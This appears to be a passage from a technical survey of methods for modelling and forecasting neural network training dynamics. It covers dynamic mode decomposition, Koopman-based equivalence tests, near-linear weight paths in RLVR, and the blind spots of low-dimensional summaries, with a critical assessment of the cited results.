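4. Write the last snapshot as a sum of modes with amplitudes $b_k$. The forecast for *s* intervals later is $\sum_k b_k \lambda_k^s \phi_k$.

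A mode fades if its eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1, stays constant if the eigenvalue is exactly 1, and grows if the absolute value is above 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe oscillations. For a million weights, *A* would have a trillion entries, so most versions of DMD first reduce the snapshots to a few principal directions and fit a small matrix to the scores.

If gradient descent on the bowl starts at (1, 1), the first three snapshots are (1, 1), (0.9, 0.5) and (0.81, 0.25). The calculation is then

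$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.81 \\ 0.5 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

DMD recovers both rates without using the loss. If the run had started at (1, 0), it would never have moved along the second axis, and no amount of data from that run would have been enough to recover the rate of 0.5.

When a network has more weights than there are recorded snapshots, some matrix *A* usually fits every recorded step perfectly, even if the snapshots are random numbers. A close fit is therefore little evidence for the model, which can only be tested on later checkpoints that were not used to fit it.

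### The first attempts to predict weights

In *Dynamical Systems and Neural Networks* (2020), Akshunna Dogra proposed using the Koopman operator to train networks. Dogra and Redman then tested the idea in *Optimizing Neural Networks via Koopman Operator Theory* (2020). They trained small networks normally while recording the weights, fitted a linear rule to the recorded weights, and then used only that rule to update the weights.

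To save computation, Dogra and Redman fitted a separate matrix for each unit, covering only the weights that feed into it. In a network with 100 layers of 100 units, one matrix for all the weights would have 10¹² entries, while the separate matrices would have 10⁸ in total. Using separate matrices assumes that each unit's weights evolve independently of the rest, which Dogra and Redman expected to be reasonable near a minimum of the loss.

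They tested it on a differential equation solver with about 150 weights and an MNIST classifier with about 17,000. The fourth column gives the number of ordinary steps needed to reach the same loss as one predicted step.

| Network | Optimizer | Runs that improved | Ordinary steps per predicted step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation solver | Adam | 84% | 0.85 | 98× |
| Equation solver | Adagrad | 92% | 1.00 | 132× |
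| Equation solver | Adadelta | 100% | 1.00 | 141× |
| MNIST classifier | Adadelta | 100% | 0.97 | 15× |

For the ten best-predicted solvers trained with Adadelta, the median error was 0.44% of the distance the weight moved. However, most of these weights moved in nearly straight lines, which any method can easily extrapolate. The MNIST weights followed curves, so they were a better test of the method.

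The speed-ups are measured only over the predicted steps and exclude the ordinary training needed to record the data. If the rule replaces a third of a run, even a 141-fold speed-up makes the whole run only about 1.5 times faster. Dogra and Redman used the same recording period for every run of a network and left open how to choose it.

Tano, Portwood and Ragusa (2020), in *Accelerating Training in Artificial Neural Networks with Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, trained a network with 2.9 million weights to predict how a pollutant spreads through the atmosphere. After every 14 ordinary training steps, they fitted DMD to each layer's weights and used it to jump 55 steps ahead. Over 3,000 epochs, this reduced the error on both training and test data about 100-fold compared with ordinary training.

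The run took 1.41 times as long, partly because the program had to copy the weights in and out after every step. Stopping it early would still have saved time, since the error fell much faster. Tano and colleagues also tested jumps of 5 to 100 steps. Lengthening the jumps reduced the error up to a point, after which it grew again, however many snapshots they used. The jumps also became less useful late in training, when the error was already small.

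In the third project of 2020, *Applications of Koopman Mode Analysis to Neural Networks*, Manojlović, Fonoberova and colleagues used the eigenvalues to diagnose training. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 1,000 epochs and applied DMD to the weights from the first 50, 100 and 500 epochs. The important eigenvalues were near 0 when computed from 50 epochs but gathered around 1 when computed from more. The researchers interpreted eigenvalues near 1 as a sign that training is nearing its end point and could stop.

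An eigenvalue near 1 shows only that some quantity changes little from one snapshot to the next. A random walk also produces such eigenvalues, because each position is close to the previous one. Eigenvalues near 1 are therefore safe to interpret only alongside the loss.

Manojlović and colleagues also used the modes to prune the network. They rebuilt the weights from the constant mode and any modes more important than it, then permanently set the smallest rebuilt weights to zero. About 75% of the weights were zero after pruning at epoch 100, and with two standard initialization methods the pruned network did as well as the unpruned one or better. But networks for MNIST usually have many more weights than they need, so showing that the modes helped would require comparing this method with simply deleting the smallest weights.

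Most later methods use predictors that are more flexible or more selective. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) lists several, including weight nowcasting, which trains a second network to forecast the weights of the first, and Predictive Differential Training, which applies Koopman forecasts selectively. By contrast, the modes that Honarvar extracts from recorded updates do not include a rule for predicting the next step.

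### Where one linear rule is not enough

A Koopman model assumes that the same map *T* applies at every step. Changing the learning rate breaks this assumption. If the learning rate on the bowl drops from 0.1 to 0.05, the eigenvalues change from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.95 and 0.75. Ten steps later, 60% and 5.6% of the errors remain, while a model fitted before the change would predict 35% and 0.1%. Most large training runs lower the learning rate gradually, so a fitted model slowly becomes less accurate.

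Data augmentation has a similar effect. Turjeman, Berkov and colleagues (2022), in *The Underlying Correlated Dynamics in Neural Training*, point out that randomly changing the inputs at each epoch also changes the update map, even in linear regression. They applied DMD to a small convolutional network trained on augmented CIFAR-10 images. With ten dimensions, DMD could not reproduce the network's performance, and with 90 the reconstruction was unstable and oscillated. DMD also failed for ResNet-18 without augmentation.

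An alternative to dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) sorts the weights into groups whose curves over time have nearly the same shape, then models each weight as a scaled and shifted copy of its group's reference weight. For ResNet-18, two groups were enough to reach the best test accuracy. This method describes a recorded run much better than DMD does, but it cannot forecast the next epoch without a rule for how the reference weights change.

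Optimizers with momentum cause a milder problem, because the next weights depend on the previous update as well as the current weights. Including earlier snapshots (time delays) among the measurements largely solves it. With plain momentum, the last two snapshots are enough to compute the next update.

Training with **several possible end points** is harder to model linearly. For example, the loss (*w*² − 1)²/4 has minima at −1 and 1. A run that starts at 0.01 ends at 1, and one that starts at −0.01 ends at −1. In a finite linear model whose forecasts settle down, the predicted end point is a fixed matrix times the starting measurements. If the measurements are continuous functions of the weights, they are almost the same for both runs, so the predicted end points are too. Adding a few more measurements of this kind does not fix this. When different random seeds lead to different end points,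 as in modular addition, forecasting therefore requires a separate linear model for each branch, or one model that can switch between rules.

Some training runs have no end point. A classifier that is already right about every training example can always lower its loss by scaling up its outputs, so its weights keep growing. *Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)* (2026) describes this problem in a small network retrained repeatedly as its data changed. When the network had to separate several classes, steady growth made up 99.5% of the weights' movement, by the paper's measure. The researchers had to change the training to suit the Koopman model by adding weight decay. This cut the share to 3.4%, and networks with predicted weights then classified perfectly.

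Flat minima are also hard to fit with a linear model, because gradient descent does not approach them exponentially. On the loss *w*⁴/4, gradient descent with very small steps follows $w = 1/\sqrt{1+2t}$ when it starts at $w = 1$. The distance to the minimum falls by 67% in the first four units of time but by only 27% in the next four, so no single eigenvalue fits. The theorem that Dogra and Redman cite for treating training as linear near a minimum requires the loss to curve in every direction, a condition that networks with redundant weights do not meet.

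Noise also biases the eigenvalues. If the recorded quantity is a noisy estimate, such as a test score, least squares underestimates how persistent it is. With noise variance a quarter of the signal variance, a true eigenvalue of 0.9 is estimated as about 0.72. Weights have no such recording error, but the randomness of the batches can still bias the fit. If a single weight takes a random walk for 50 checkpoints, fitting the next value as a constant plus a multiple of the current one gives a multiple of about 0.9 on average, when the true multiple is 1. The fitted model then wrongly predicts that the weight will settle toward an end point.

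With time delays, a random walk can even look perfectly predictable. The principal component scores of an ideal random walk in many dimensions are cosines, and cosines obey an exact linear rule:

$$c_{t+1} = 2\cos(\pi k/n)\,c_t - c_{t-1}$$

This rule has eigenvalues of absolute value 1, which move closer to 1 as the number of checkpoints *n* grows. It fits every recorded score exactly, but it predicts that the walk will turn around and retrace its path after the recording ends. The best forecast for a random walk is that it will stay where it is.

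### Deciding whether two trainings are the same process

The review *Koopman operator theory* (2026) highlights two uses of these methods in studying training: pruning, and identifying when two apparently different training processes are equivalent. The second use requires a definition of "equivalent". Loss curves are a poor guide, since two runs can differ in loss just because one started from worse weights. Positions in weight space are also a poor guide, since they change when units swap places.

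Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, use topological conjugacy. Two update maps $T_1$ and $T_2$ are conjugate if there is a continuous, reversible translation *h* between their weights, with a continuous inverse, such that

$$h(T_1(w)) = T_2(h(w))$$

Taking a step in one process and then translating into the other's coordinates gives the same result as translating first and then taking a step in the other process. Each run of one process is therefore a run of the other in different coordinates.

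Conjugate processes share Koopman eigenvalues. Suppose *f* is an eigenfunction of the second process, so that $f(T_2(v)) = \lambda f(v)$. Then

$$f(h(T_1(w))) = f(T_2(h(w))) = \lambda f(h(w))$$

so the observable *f*(*h*(*w*)) has the same eigenvalue in the first process. Redman and colleagues cite a theorem for the converse: if both processes are heading for a stable end point, matching eigenvalues imply conjugacy. The theorem does not cover chaotic systems. Swapping units leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so no one has to match the units of two networks first.

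Comparing eigenvalues tests for translations that are smooth in both directions, whereas topological conjugacy requires only continuity in both directions. For example, the map *v* = *w*³ is continuous and reversible, and it turns the process *w* → 0.9*w* into *v* → 0.729*v*. The two processes are therefore topologically conjugate, although 0.9 is not an eigenvalue of the second for any smooth observable.

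Estimated eigenvalues never match exactly, so Redman and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between two sets of eigenvalues. They pooled the sets, split the pool at random many times and counted how often the random sets were at least as far apart as the real ones. A low percentage suggests a real difference. They checked the method on mirror descent and gradient descent, two optimizers known to be conjugate in a particular setting. The random sets were at least as far apart in 25% of splits, so the test correctly found no clear difference. When they compared either optimizer with an unrelated search method, the percentage was 0%.

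Redman and colleagues next compared MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 5, 10 or 40 units, training 25 of each. The eigenvalues for 5 and 40 units did not overlap, while those for 10 and 40 were much closer. They conclude that narrow and wide networks train in fundamentally different ways, and that going from 10 to 40 units mainly adds capacity.

The evidence for this is mixed. A test on the measured distances gave significant results, but in the random splits the figure was 55% for 5 against 40 units and 81% for 10 against 40, and neither is close to significant. Strict conjugacy is also impossible here, because a 40-unit network has about four times as many weights as a 10-unit one, and no continuous, reversible map exists between spaces of different dimensions. At best, the networks could share the dynamics that a few leading modes describe.

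For convolutional networks, Redman and colleagues split the first epoch of training into windows of 100 steps. In both LeNet, a small early design, and ResNet-20, the first window was the most distinctive and the dynamics settled after about 700 steps, which matches earlier work based on losses and gradients. The two networks' eigenvalues differed significantly in each of the first four windows. Redman and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but they trained LeNet on MNIST and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, so the data could equally be the cause.

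Their last comparison, on grokking, used small transformers trained on modular addition, 20 normally and 20 with the weight norm held constant, which prevents the delay in generalization. During the first 100 steps, the test losses were nearly the same, but the eigenvalues already differed. The normally trained networks had a pair of complex eigenvalues with absolute value above 1, meaning a growing oscillation, while the corresponding pair for the constrained networks was close to 1.

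Redman and colleagues suggest that eigenvalues might predict grokking. The experiment does not show this, because holding the norm constant changes the update map directly and would probably change the eigenvalues whether or not it affected grokking. A better test would use one training setup in which some seeds grok and others generalize early. The theorem also requires that the networks be approaching a stable end point, and the growing oscillation suggests that the normal networks were not yet doing so.

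### Nearly straight paths in reinforcement learning

The simplest linear model is a straight line, where every step adds the same amount. In 2025 and 2026, several groups found that language models follow nearly straight paths during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics, a program checks the answers, and each update makes successful attempts more likely.

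Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, calculated how much each weight matrix changed during RLVR and kept only the rank-1 part of the change, the largest term in its singular value decomposition. A rank-1 matrix is one column of numbers times one row, so a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix of this kind can be described with 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. They scaled this part up to the size of the full change and added it to the original model, which then reached an average of 99% of the trained model's performance on reasoning tests. The same procedure did not work after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers.

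Cai and colleagues also call the rank-1 part linear, citing an average *R*² of 0.91. But that *R*² measures how well a linear formula predicts test accuracy from the direction of the change, not how steadily the weights move over time. A high *R*² is also easy to get, because each direction has thousands of entries and there are far fewer checkpoints. Their forecasts are more convincing. By predicting the final change from an early part of training, they made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping over 96% of the performance.

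Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, tested whether weights change linearly over time by fitting a line to each one. In RLVR, *R*² was typically near 0.8 and exceeded 0.7 for over 70% of the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, it was about 0.4. A random walk without drift has an average *R*² of about 0.44 against time, so the fine-tuning result is not evidence of a trend, but the RLVR result is clearly higher than chance would produce.

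The result held across 13 settings, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion weights and three RLVR algorithms. Wang and colleagues ruled out some simple causes by showing that the paths stayed straight with a learning rate ten times higher, with a plain optimizer in place of AdamW, and without any fine-tuning beforehand. The models' log-probabilities for tokens in fixed texts also changed in nearly straight lines. In principle, small changes to both the weights and the inputs of a layer add a curved term, but it is tiny. If each changes by 1%, the straight terms come to about 2% and the curved one to 0.01%.

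Wang and colleagues think noise makes RLVR trajectories straighter. RLVR rewards or penalizes a whole answer, including steps that had nothing to do with the result. Over many answers these errors largely cancel, leaving a steady push toward patterns common in successful answers. When they added noise to supervised fine-tuning, the median *R*² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell as they added more. Noise therefore seems to contribute, but it did not make fine-tuning as straight as RLVR. Their mathematical argument also applies only near the starting weights, and its error bound grows with distance from them.

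Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, use "rank-1" in a different sense. They treat the change in a weight matrix at each step as one long vector and find the single direction that best fits all of these vectors. They claim that the matrix moves along a line through weight space, though the change itself can have any rank. The distance along that line grew almost linearly with training, with an *R*² above 0.98 for most matrices.

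Neither this *R*² nor the explained variance is much higher than a high-dimensional random walk would give. When such a walk is measured from its start, the distance along the leading direction follows a quarter of a sine wave, which has an *R*² of 0.96 against time. For a matrix that Wei and colleagues present as typical, the leading direction held 81% of the variance in the top five directions, compared with the 84% it would hold in a random walk.

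The forecasts are much better evidence, since continuing a random walk in a straight line would not make a model better at mathematics. Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models for 500 steps. For the two smaller ones, they used only the first 75 steps to predict the weights at step 500:

| Model | Accuracy before RLVR | Forecast for step 100 | Forecast for step 500 | Actual RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
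| 1.5 billion weights | 48.2% | 67.8% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| 4 billion weights | 64.0% | 79.6% | 85.6% | 85.5% |

Most of the improvement had appeared by step 100, soon after the observed steps ended, so the long extrapolation needed to add only the last 4 to 6 points. Wei and colleagues also tried four window lengths, and 75 steps gave the best result for both models on the same test.

Straight-line forecasts eventually fail. With a 50-step window, those for the 8-billion-weight model scored 84.7% at step 500 but 22.7% at step 1,000, far below the model's 73.9% before RLVR. Longer windows fixed this drop for the 8-billion-weight model but worsened it for the 4-billion-weight one. Wang and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they extended the line between steps 0 and 300, with accuracy peaking near step 900.

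Straight-line extrapolation must eventually fail, because the line continues indefinitely while training stops. Suppose each step closes 0.1% of the remaining distance to an end point. After 100 steps the path is nearly straight and 9.5% complete. A line through those steps would reach the end point at about step 1,050, when the real path is only 65% complete. It is therefore hard to distinguish steady drift from slow convergence using only an early stretch of training.

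Wang and colleagues dealt with this by returning regularly to real training. They alternated 20 real steps with 100 extrapolated ones and reached 38% on a 2024 mathematics competition after 180 real steps. Ordinary RLVR took 1,100 steps, hence their reported 6.1-fold speed-up. Reaching 40% required a more cautious schedule and 900 real steps, a speed-up of only 1.6-fold.

Other results contradict the claim of linearity. In *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) fitted lines to the rank-1 parts at ten checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the updates, *R*² was below zero, meaning the lines predicted worse than the average of those five checkpoints would have. But this test is demanding. If a quantity rises by 1 at each checkpoint, from 11 to 15, and every prediction is too high by 2, *R*²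 is −1 although the predictions are off by less than 20%. Chen and colleagues instead trained a nonlinear predictor, which reduced the computation needed for RLVR by about 37.5%.

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, dispute that the changes are nearly rank-1. The largest singular value stood out in almost every layer, but the many smaller ones together made up most of the change. The rank-1 part therefore has to be scaled up before it has much effect. If it holds 10% of the squared size of a change, for example, it must be multiplied by about 3.2 to match the size of the full change.

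The smaller terms also affect abilities that mathematics tests do not measure. When Ye and colleagues kept only the enlarged rank-1 part of a 32-billion-weight model's RLVR training, the model's score for following instructions fell from 53% to 47% and its safety score fell from 87% to 82%. Three of the four other models also scored lower on safety. The exception, a Llama model whose safety score rose from 45% to 66%, was trained with supervised fine-tuning as well as RLVR. Some of the declines may come from enlarging the rank-1 part rather than from removing the rest.

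## What a low-dimensional summary leaves out

Keeping only the largest part of an RLVR update can preserve a model's mathematical ability but lose some of its safety behavior. Other summaries have similar gaps because they keep what varies most, or what someone chose to measure, and drop the rest. Researchers have added measurements to fill these gaps, with mixed success.

### Rare behavior

Suppose a researcher records 10,000 outputs at evenly spaced checkpoints. Halfway through training, 9,990 of them switch from 0 to 1 together, and the other ten switch later. An output that is 0 for a fraction *f* of the checkpoints and 1 for the rest has a variance of *f*(1 − *f*), which is never more than 1/4. The late outputs' share of the total variance is therefore

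$$\frac{10f(1-f)}{9{,}990 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 10f(1-f)} \le 0.1\%$$

If the ten outputs switch 90% of the way through training, they account for 0.04% of the variance. PC1 follows the large group, and its score moves only 0.02% as far when the ten switch as it did halfway through. PC2 shows the late change, but only because nothing else in the example varies. It explains 0.03% of the variance, and a long random walk has 43 components that each explain more than that. In a real run, other variation could easily hide a change this small, even if the ten outputs were the only ones that recorded how a model responds to dangerous requests.

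A behavior that no probe input triggers contributes nothing to any component, so keeping more components would not help.

The last few points of accuracy can take many more components to recover, even when the probe inputs cover them. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) applies PCA to the weight paths of networks with up to 2.2 million weights and rebuilds the final networks from the leading components. Two to six components were enough to recover 95% of the original accuracy in all 15 training setups, but recovering 99% took more than 30 in some. The leading components mostly captured structure that the network's tasks shared, and one task needed many more components for its last 2–3% of accuracy.

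Targeted probe inputs can reveal changes in a model's behavior that don't show up in its average loss or in the main direction of its weights' movement. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* tracks a transformer's accuracy on a separate task with unfamiliar inputs. Over 10,000 steps, this accuracy swung between 40% and 78% in one run and between 20% and 67% in another. Meanwhile, the loss on ordinary text fell steadily from about 10 to 1.2, and the weights drifted steadily, mostly along a single direction.

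Hoogland and colleagues similarly had to test their regression model on unusual inputs to discover that it was getting worse on them. The decline appeared when the inputs had more than three times their usual variance. Such tests work well, but only for behavior that someone already suspects.

### Dependence on the probe inputs

Mao and colleagues tested how many images their maps of classifiers needed. They recalculated the InPCA axes using only some of the images, then checked how well the new axes preserved the original distances between models. As few as 50 of the 50,000 training images, or 10 of the 10,000 test images, were enough to preserve most of those distances.

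The distance between two classifiers is an average over images. Most images follow similar learning curves, so the distance can be estimated from a few of them, which reduces the computation needed to map large models.

For the same reason, the test is a poor check on unusual images. If one image in 1,000 is of some rare type, a random sample of 50 has a 95% chance of containing none. The original distances would barely reveal the omission, because they are averages too. Suppose two models are each 99.75% sure of opposite classes on every rare image but agree on all the others. The distance between them is only 0.0023, compared with about 0.1 for typical networks of the same family at equal progress. A map could put these two models at the same point and still preserve distances very well overall.

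Single-number summaries have the same weakness, since a classifier can have a progress of 1 after learning nothing about a third of its images.

Reference solutions can help researchers choose better probe inputs. Comparing Carroll and colleagues' two reference predictors, for example, shows that the predictions early in each sequence are the ones worth recording.

### Internal changes with the same outputs

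A network's internal structure can change before its outputs do. An induction head in the second layer works only if it reads from the directions that a previous-token head in the first layer writes to. Hoogland and colleagues measured this overlap, called composition, throughout the training of their small language model.

The heads that would later form the induction mechanism began to compose near the start of the second stage. This was thousands of steps before the mechanism was visible in the model's outputs or in the heads' characteristic attention patterns, which developed only in the third and fourth stages.

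This is a good example of what structural metrics can add, but Hoogland and colleagues could look up which heads ended up in the mechanism after training and trace them back. Someone monitoring a run in progress would have to watch every pair of heads and decide which increases mattered.

Two fully trained models can produce the same outputs in different ways. For example, a network that stores every answer to addition modulo 113 in a table and a network that calculates each answer would agree on every sum. They would therefore occupy the same point in prediction space, whatever probe inputs were chosen.

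Models with identical outputs can respond differently to further training. For example, in a unit that computes *a* · max(0, *wx*), dividing *w* by 8 and multiplying *a* by 8 leaves the output unchanged for every input. But at *x* = 1, the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights is *w*² + *a*², which rises from 2 to about 64 if both weights start at 1. A small step of gradient descent on that input would therefore change the output about 32 times as much.

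Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, applied this rescaling to a quarter of the hidden units in small networks and then trained copies briefly on new tasks. After subtracting the difference expected from measurement noise, the copies' improvement differed from that of the original networks by a median of 0.21 standard deviations for rescaling by a factor of 2, 0.68 for a factor of 4 and 1.45 for a factor of 8. A map of outputs would show no difference between the original and rescaled networks.

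Weight metrics would show the rescaling, but they also respond to changes that never affect behavior, so it helps to record both weights and outputs. The local learning coefficient is a more selective structural measure, but Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to stand out in it as separate stages.

### Events between checkpoints

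A Pythia model trains on about 2.1 billion tokens in the 1,000 steps between most of its checkpoints. An ability that appeared and vanished within that interval would not appear in the saved outputs, and a score that rose and fell once every 1,000 steps would look constant.

In one experiment, Hofmann and Mäder found that networks can recover quickly from a large disturbance. Every 400 updates, they reset the 25 least active of the 128 units in each hidden layer. Immediately after a reset, the networks responded very differently to training on a new task, with an effect of 10.4 relative to ordinary variation between networks. The effect was approximately zero 100 and 200 updates after a reset, but 0.39 after 300, which Hofmann and Mäder could not explain. A researcher who applied this measure only to networks saved 100 updates after each reset would have missed the disturbance.

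Saving more checkpoints can correct the shape of a path. For example, the sharp corner that Olsson and colleagues had seen became rounded. Honarvar tested how this affects the number of important directions, using small transformers that continued repeated patterns. When the interval between checkpoints fell from 1,000 steps to 100, the average number of modes needed to cover 90% of the effect on the outputs rose from 2 to 3. Five modes still reproduced the combined effect of all the modes, with an *R*² above 0.96 in every run. The leading directions changed more than their number did.

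Extra checkpoints are most useful where the network changes fastest. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies the output layer of several language models, which turns internal signals into scores for each token. In the Pythia models, the layer's leading directions moved most between steps 128 and 512, a range with only three checkpoints, including both ends.

Saving the full model at every step would solve the problem but is rarely practical. For the 70-million-weight Pythia model, it would take about 40 terabytes at four bytes per weight. It takes less storage to record a few measurements at every step and save the full model less often. Training programs already record the loss at every step, and the two failed PolyPythias runs were visible as sudden spikes in it.

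### From a change to an explanation

A component or latent state can show that something changed without showing what changed. Hoogland and colleagues needed separate tests to interpret their training stages, and even then found no significant development in the last stage of either model. They also warn that principal components may have no direct interpretation.

Van der Wal and colleagues hoped to link the states in their training maps to the formation of mechanisms such as induction heads. Comparing runs with different random seeds could have suggested a connection if the runs that changed state early also formed induction heads early. But every run of the 160-million-weight model made its first transition at step 2,000, so there were no differences in timing to compare. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to intervene in training instead.

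Honarvar's experiment, in which blocking directions greatly slowed learning, is an intervention of this kind. In a further control, Honarvar blocked versions of the leading modes with the weights scrambled within each layer's matrices, and the transformers learned as well as usual. The specific pattern of weights in the leading modes therefore matters for learning. But the method does not identify which attention heads use that pattern or what they compute.

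Comparing a path with random walks can show how much of its low dimensionality needs explaining. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) makes this comparison for the paths input vectors take as they are optimized to compress text for a language model. The same question applies to the paths a model's own weights take during training. For the smallest model, with 135 million weights, the input-vector paths needed an average of 13.1 components to explain 99% of their variance, compared with 14.7 for random walks with matching steps. Results were similar for models with up to 1.7 billion weights, so much of the low dimensionality could come simply from adding up steps.

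At 8 billion weights, the paths needed 83 components, more than the matching random walks. The paper interprets the excess as organized structure, but the count alone shows only that these paths differ from that kind of random walk.

### Describing finished runs and forecasting unfinished ones

A summary of a finished run can fit its outcome very well without forecasting it. For example, the training maps of the largest PolyPythias matched final accuracy almost perfectly but could not predict it reliably until late in training. Honarvar has not tested whether modes from early training predict later behavior. Part of a summary's fit may also be built in, as when the share of time spent in a final state depends directly on when the run converged.

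A fair test of a forecasting model withholds the later checkpoints and includes runs that were not used to fit the model. The method in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (Naik, Nguyen and Singh, 2026) passed such a test with 23,788 runs of small image classifiers. It predicted final accuracy from the training settings and the first five epochs of metrics, including loss, accuracy, gradient consistency and weight growth. On held-out settings, its *R*² was 0.92 to 0.99 across six combinations of network and dataset.

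These runs lasted at most 15 epochs, so the forecasts used a third of the training in the longest ones. The runs had very different learning rates and other settings, and some failed completely. That makes their outcomes easier to tell apart than those of runs that differ only in random seed, although Naik and colleagues deliberately included many borderline cases. Adding metrics of the gradients and weights to the loss and accuracy curves helped in every combination, but the benefit ranged from negligible to substantial.

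Hofmann and Mäder asked the stricter question of whether the training path adds anything to a thorough measurement of the current checkpoint. They trained small networks on a series of tasks and predicted how quickly each network would learn a new task. Their baseline used 748 measurements of the current network. They then added a summary of its training history with at most four dimensions. They had decided in advance to count the summary as useful only if it reduced the error by at least 10%.

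The summary increased the error by 21%, with a 90% interval from 92% worse to 8% better. Some of this increase came from overfitting, because there were only 24 training histories to fit the models. A simpler summary made almost no difference. The result is evidence against a large benefit from history in this setting, but the test set had only six histories. Hofmann and Mäder estimate that reliably detecting a 10% improvement would take 195 to 276 histories.

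Their second experiment was larger and found a benefit early in training. They trained 1,560 networks on 13 families of mathematical functions for up to 240 epochs and forecast each network's final error. They tested the forecasters on one family at a time after fitting them to the other 12. The table gives the average error of the forecasts, on a logarithmic scale:

| Basis of the forecast | After 12 epochs | After 24 epochs | After 48 epochs |
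|---|---|---|---|
| Current validation error, assumed to stay the same | 0.680 | 0.496 | 0.319 |
| Model of the latest metrics | 0.545 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| Compact summary of the history | 0.474 | 0.392 | 0.316 |

After 12 epochs, the summary's forecasts were 30% better than assuming that the validation error would stay the same. After 48 epochs, the two were not clearly different. The summary's forecasts were still better than those from the model of the latest metrics, but that model was a weak baseline by then because it did worse than assuming no change.

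Hofmann and Mäder suggest that a run's history helps forecasting only until the current state becomes informative. They proposed this after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. If it is right, summaries of the path will be most useful for forecasting early in a run, when stopping a bad run also saves the most computation.

### How large the models have been

The methods have reached very different scales. As of late 2026, these are the largest known examples:

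| Method | Largest model (weights) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PCA of losses on fixed tokens | 13 billion | Olsson and colleagues |
| Essential dynamics with forms | 3 million | Hoogland and colleagues |
| Joint PCA with known solutions | 2.65 million | Carroll and colleagues |
| InPCA of predictions | 43.9 million | Mao and colleagues |
| Leading directions of weight changes, one matrix at a time | 8 billion | Wei and colleagues |
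| Hidden Markov models | 410 million | van der Wal and colleagues |
| Dynamic mode decomposition | about 11 million | Turjeman and colleagues |
| Straight lines fitted to weights | 32 billion | Wang and colleagues |

The figure for dynamic mode decomposition is for ResNet-18, where the method failed. The largest network it clearly helped was Tano and colleagues' pollution model, with 2.9 million weights. The results for the two largest networks in the weight results come from reinforcement learning after pretraining, where the changes are smaller and more regular, so they do not show that pretraining is equally simple at that scale.

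Hidden Markov models are hard to scale because they need many training runs. Elgaar and Amiri report that training a one-billion-parameter Pythia model took 5,700 A100 GPU-hours. Forty runs, the number Hu and colleagues used for most of their maps, would take 228,000. Elgaar and Amiri trained models of this size with only two of their four data orders and did not include them in their shared map. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a larger set, with ten runs of a seven-billion-parameter language model using different seeds and 21 checkpoints per run, but the checkpoints are not public.

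Larger models may also need more dimensions. *Learning to Read Out* applies PCA to the output layers of models with up to seven billion weights. In one analysis, it pools every token's vector from all of a model's checkpoints and fits a single 256-dimensional subspace to them. The subspace explained 41% of the variance for the 160-million-weight Pythia model but only 23% for the one-billion-weight model.

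Much of that drop comes from the models' widths. The vectors have 768 dimensions in the smaller model and 2,048 in the larger one, so 256 dimensions would explain 33% and 12.5% of the variance even if the variance were spread evenly. The pooled variance also includes differences between tokens, so these percentages are not comparable with those for a single training path. Describing each vector with a few features from a large shared list explained 92% and 86%. The output layers therefore have a simple structure in this sense, although they do not fit into a small linear subspace.
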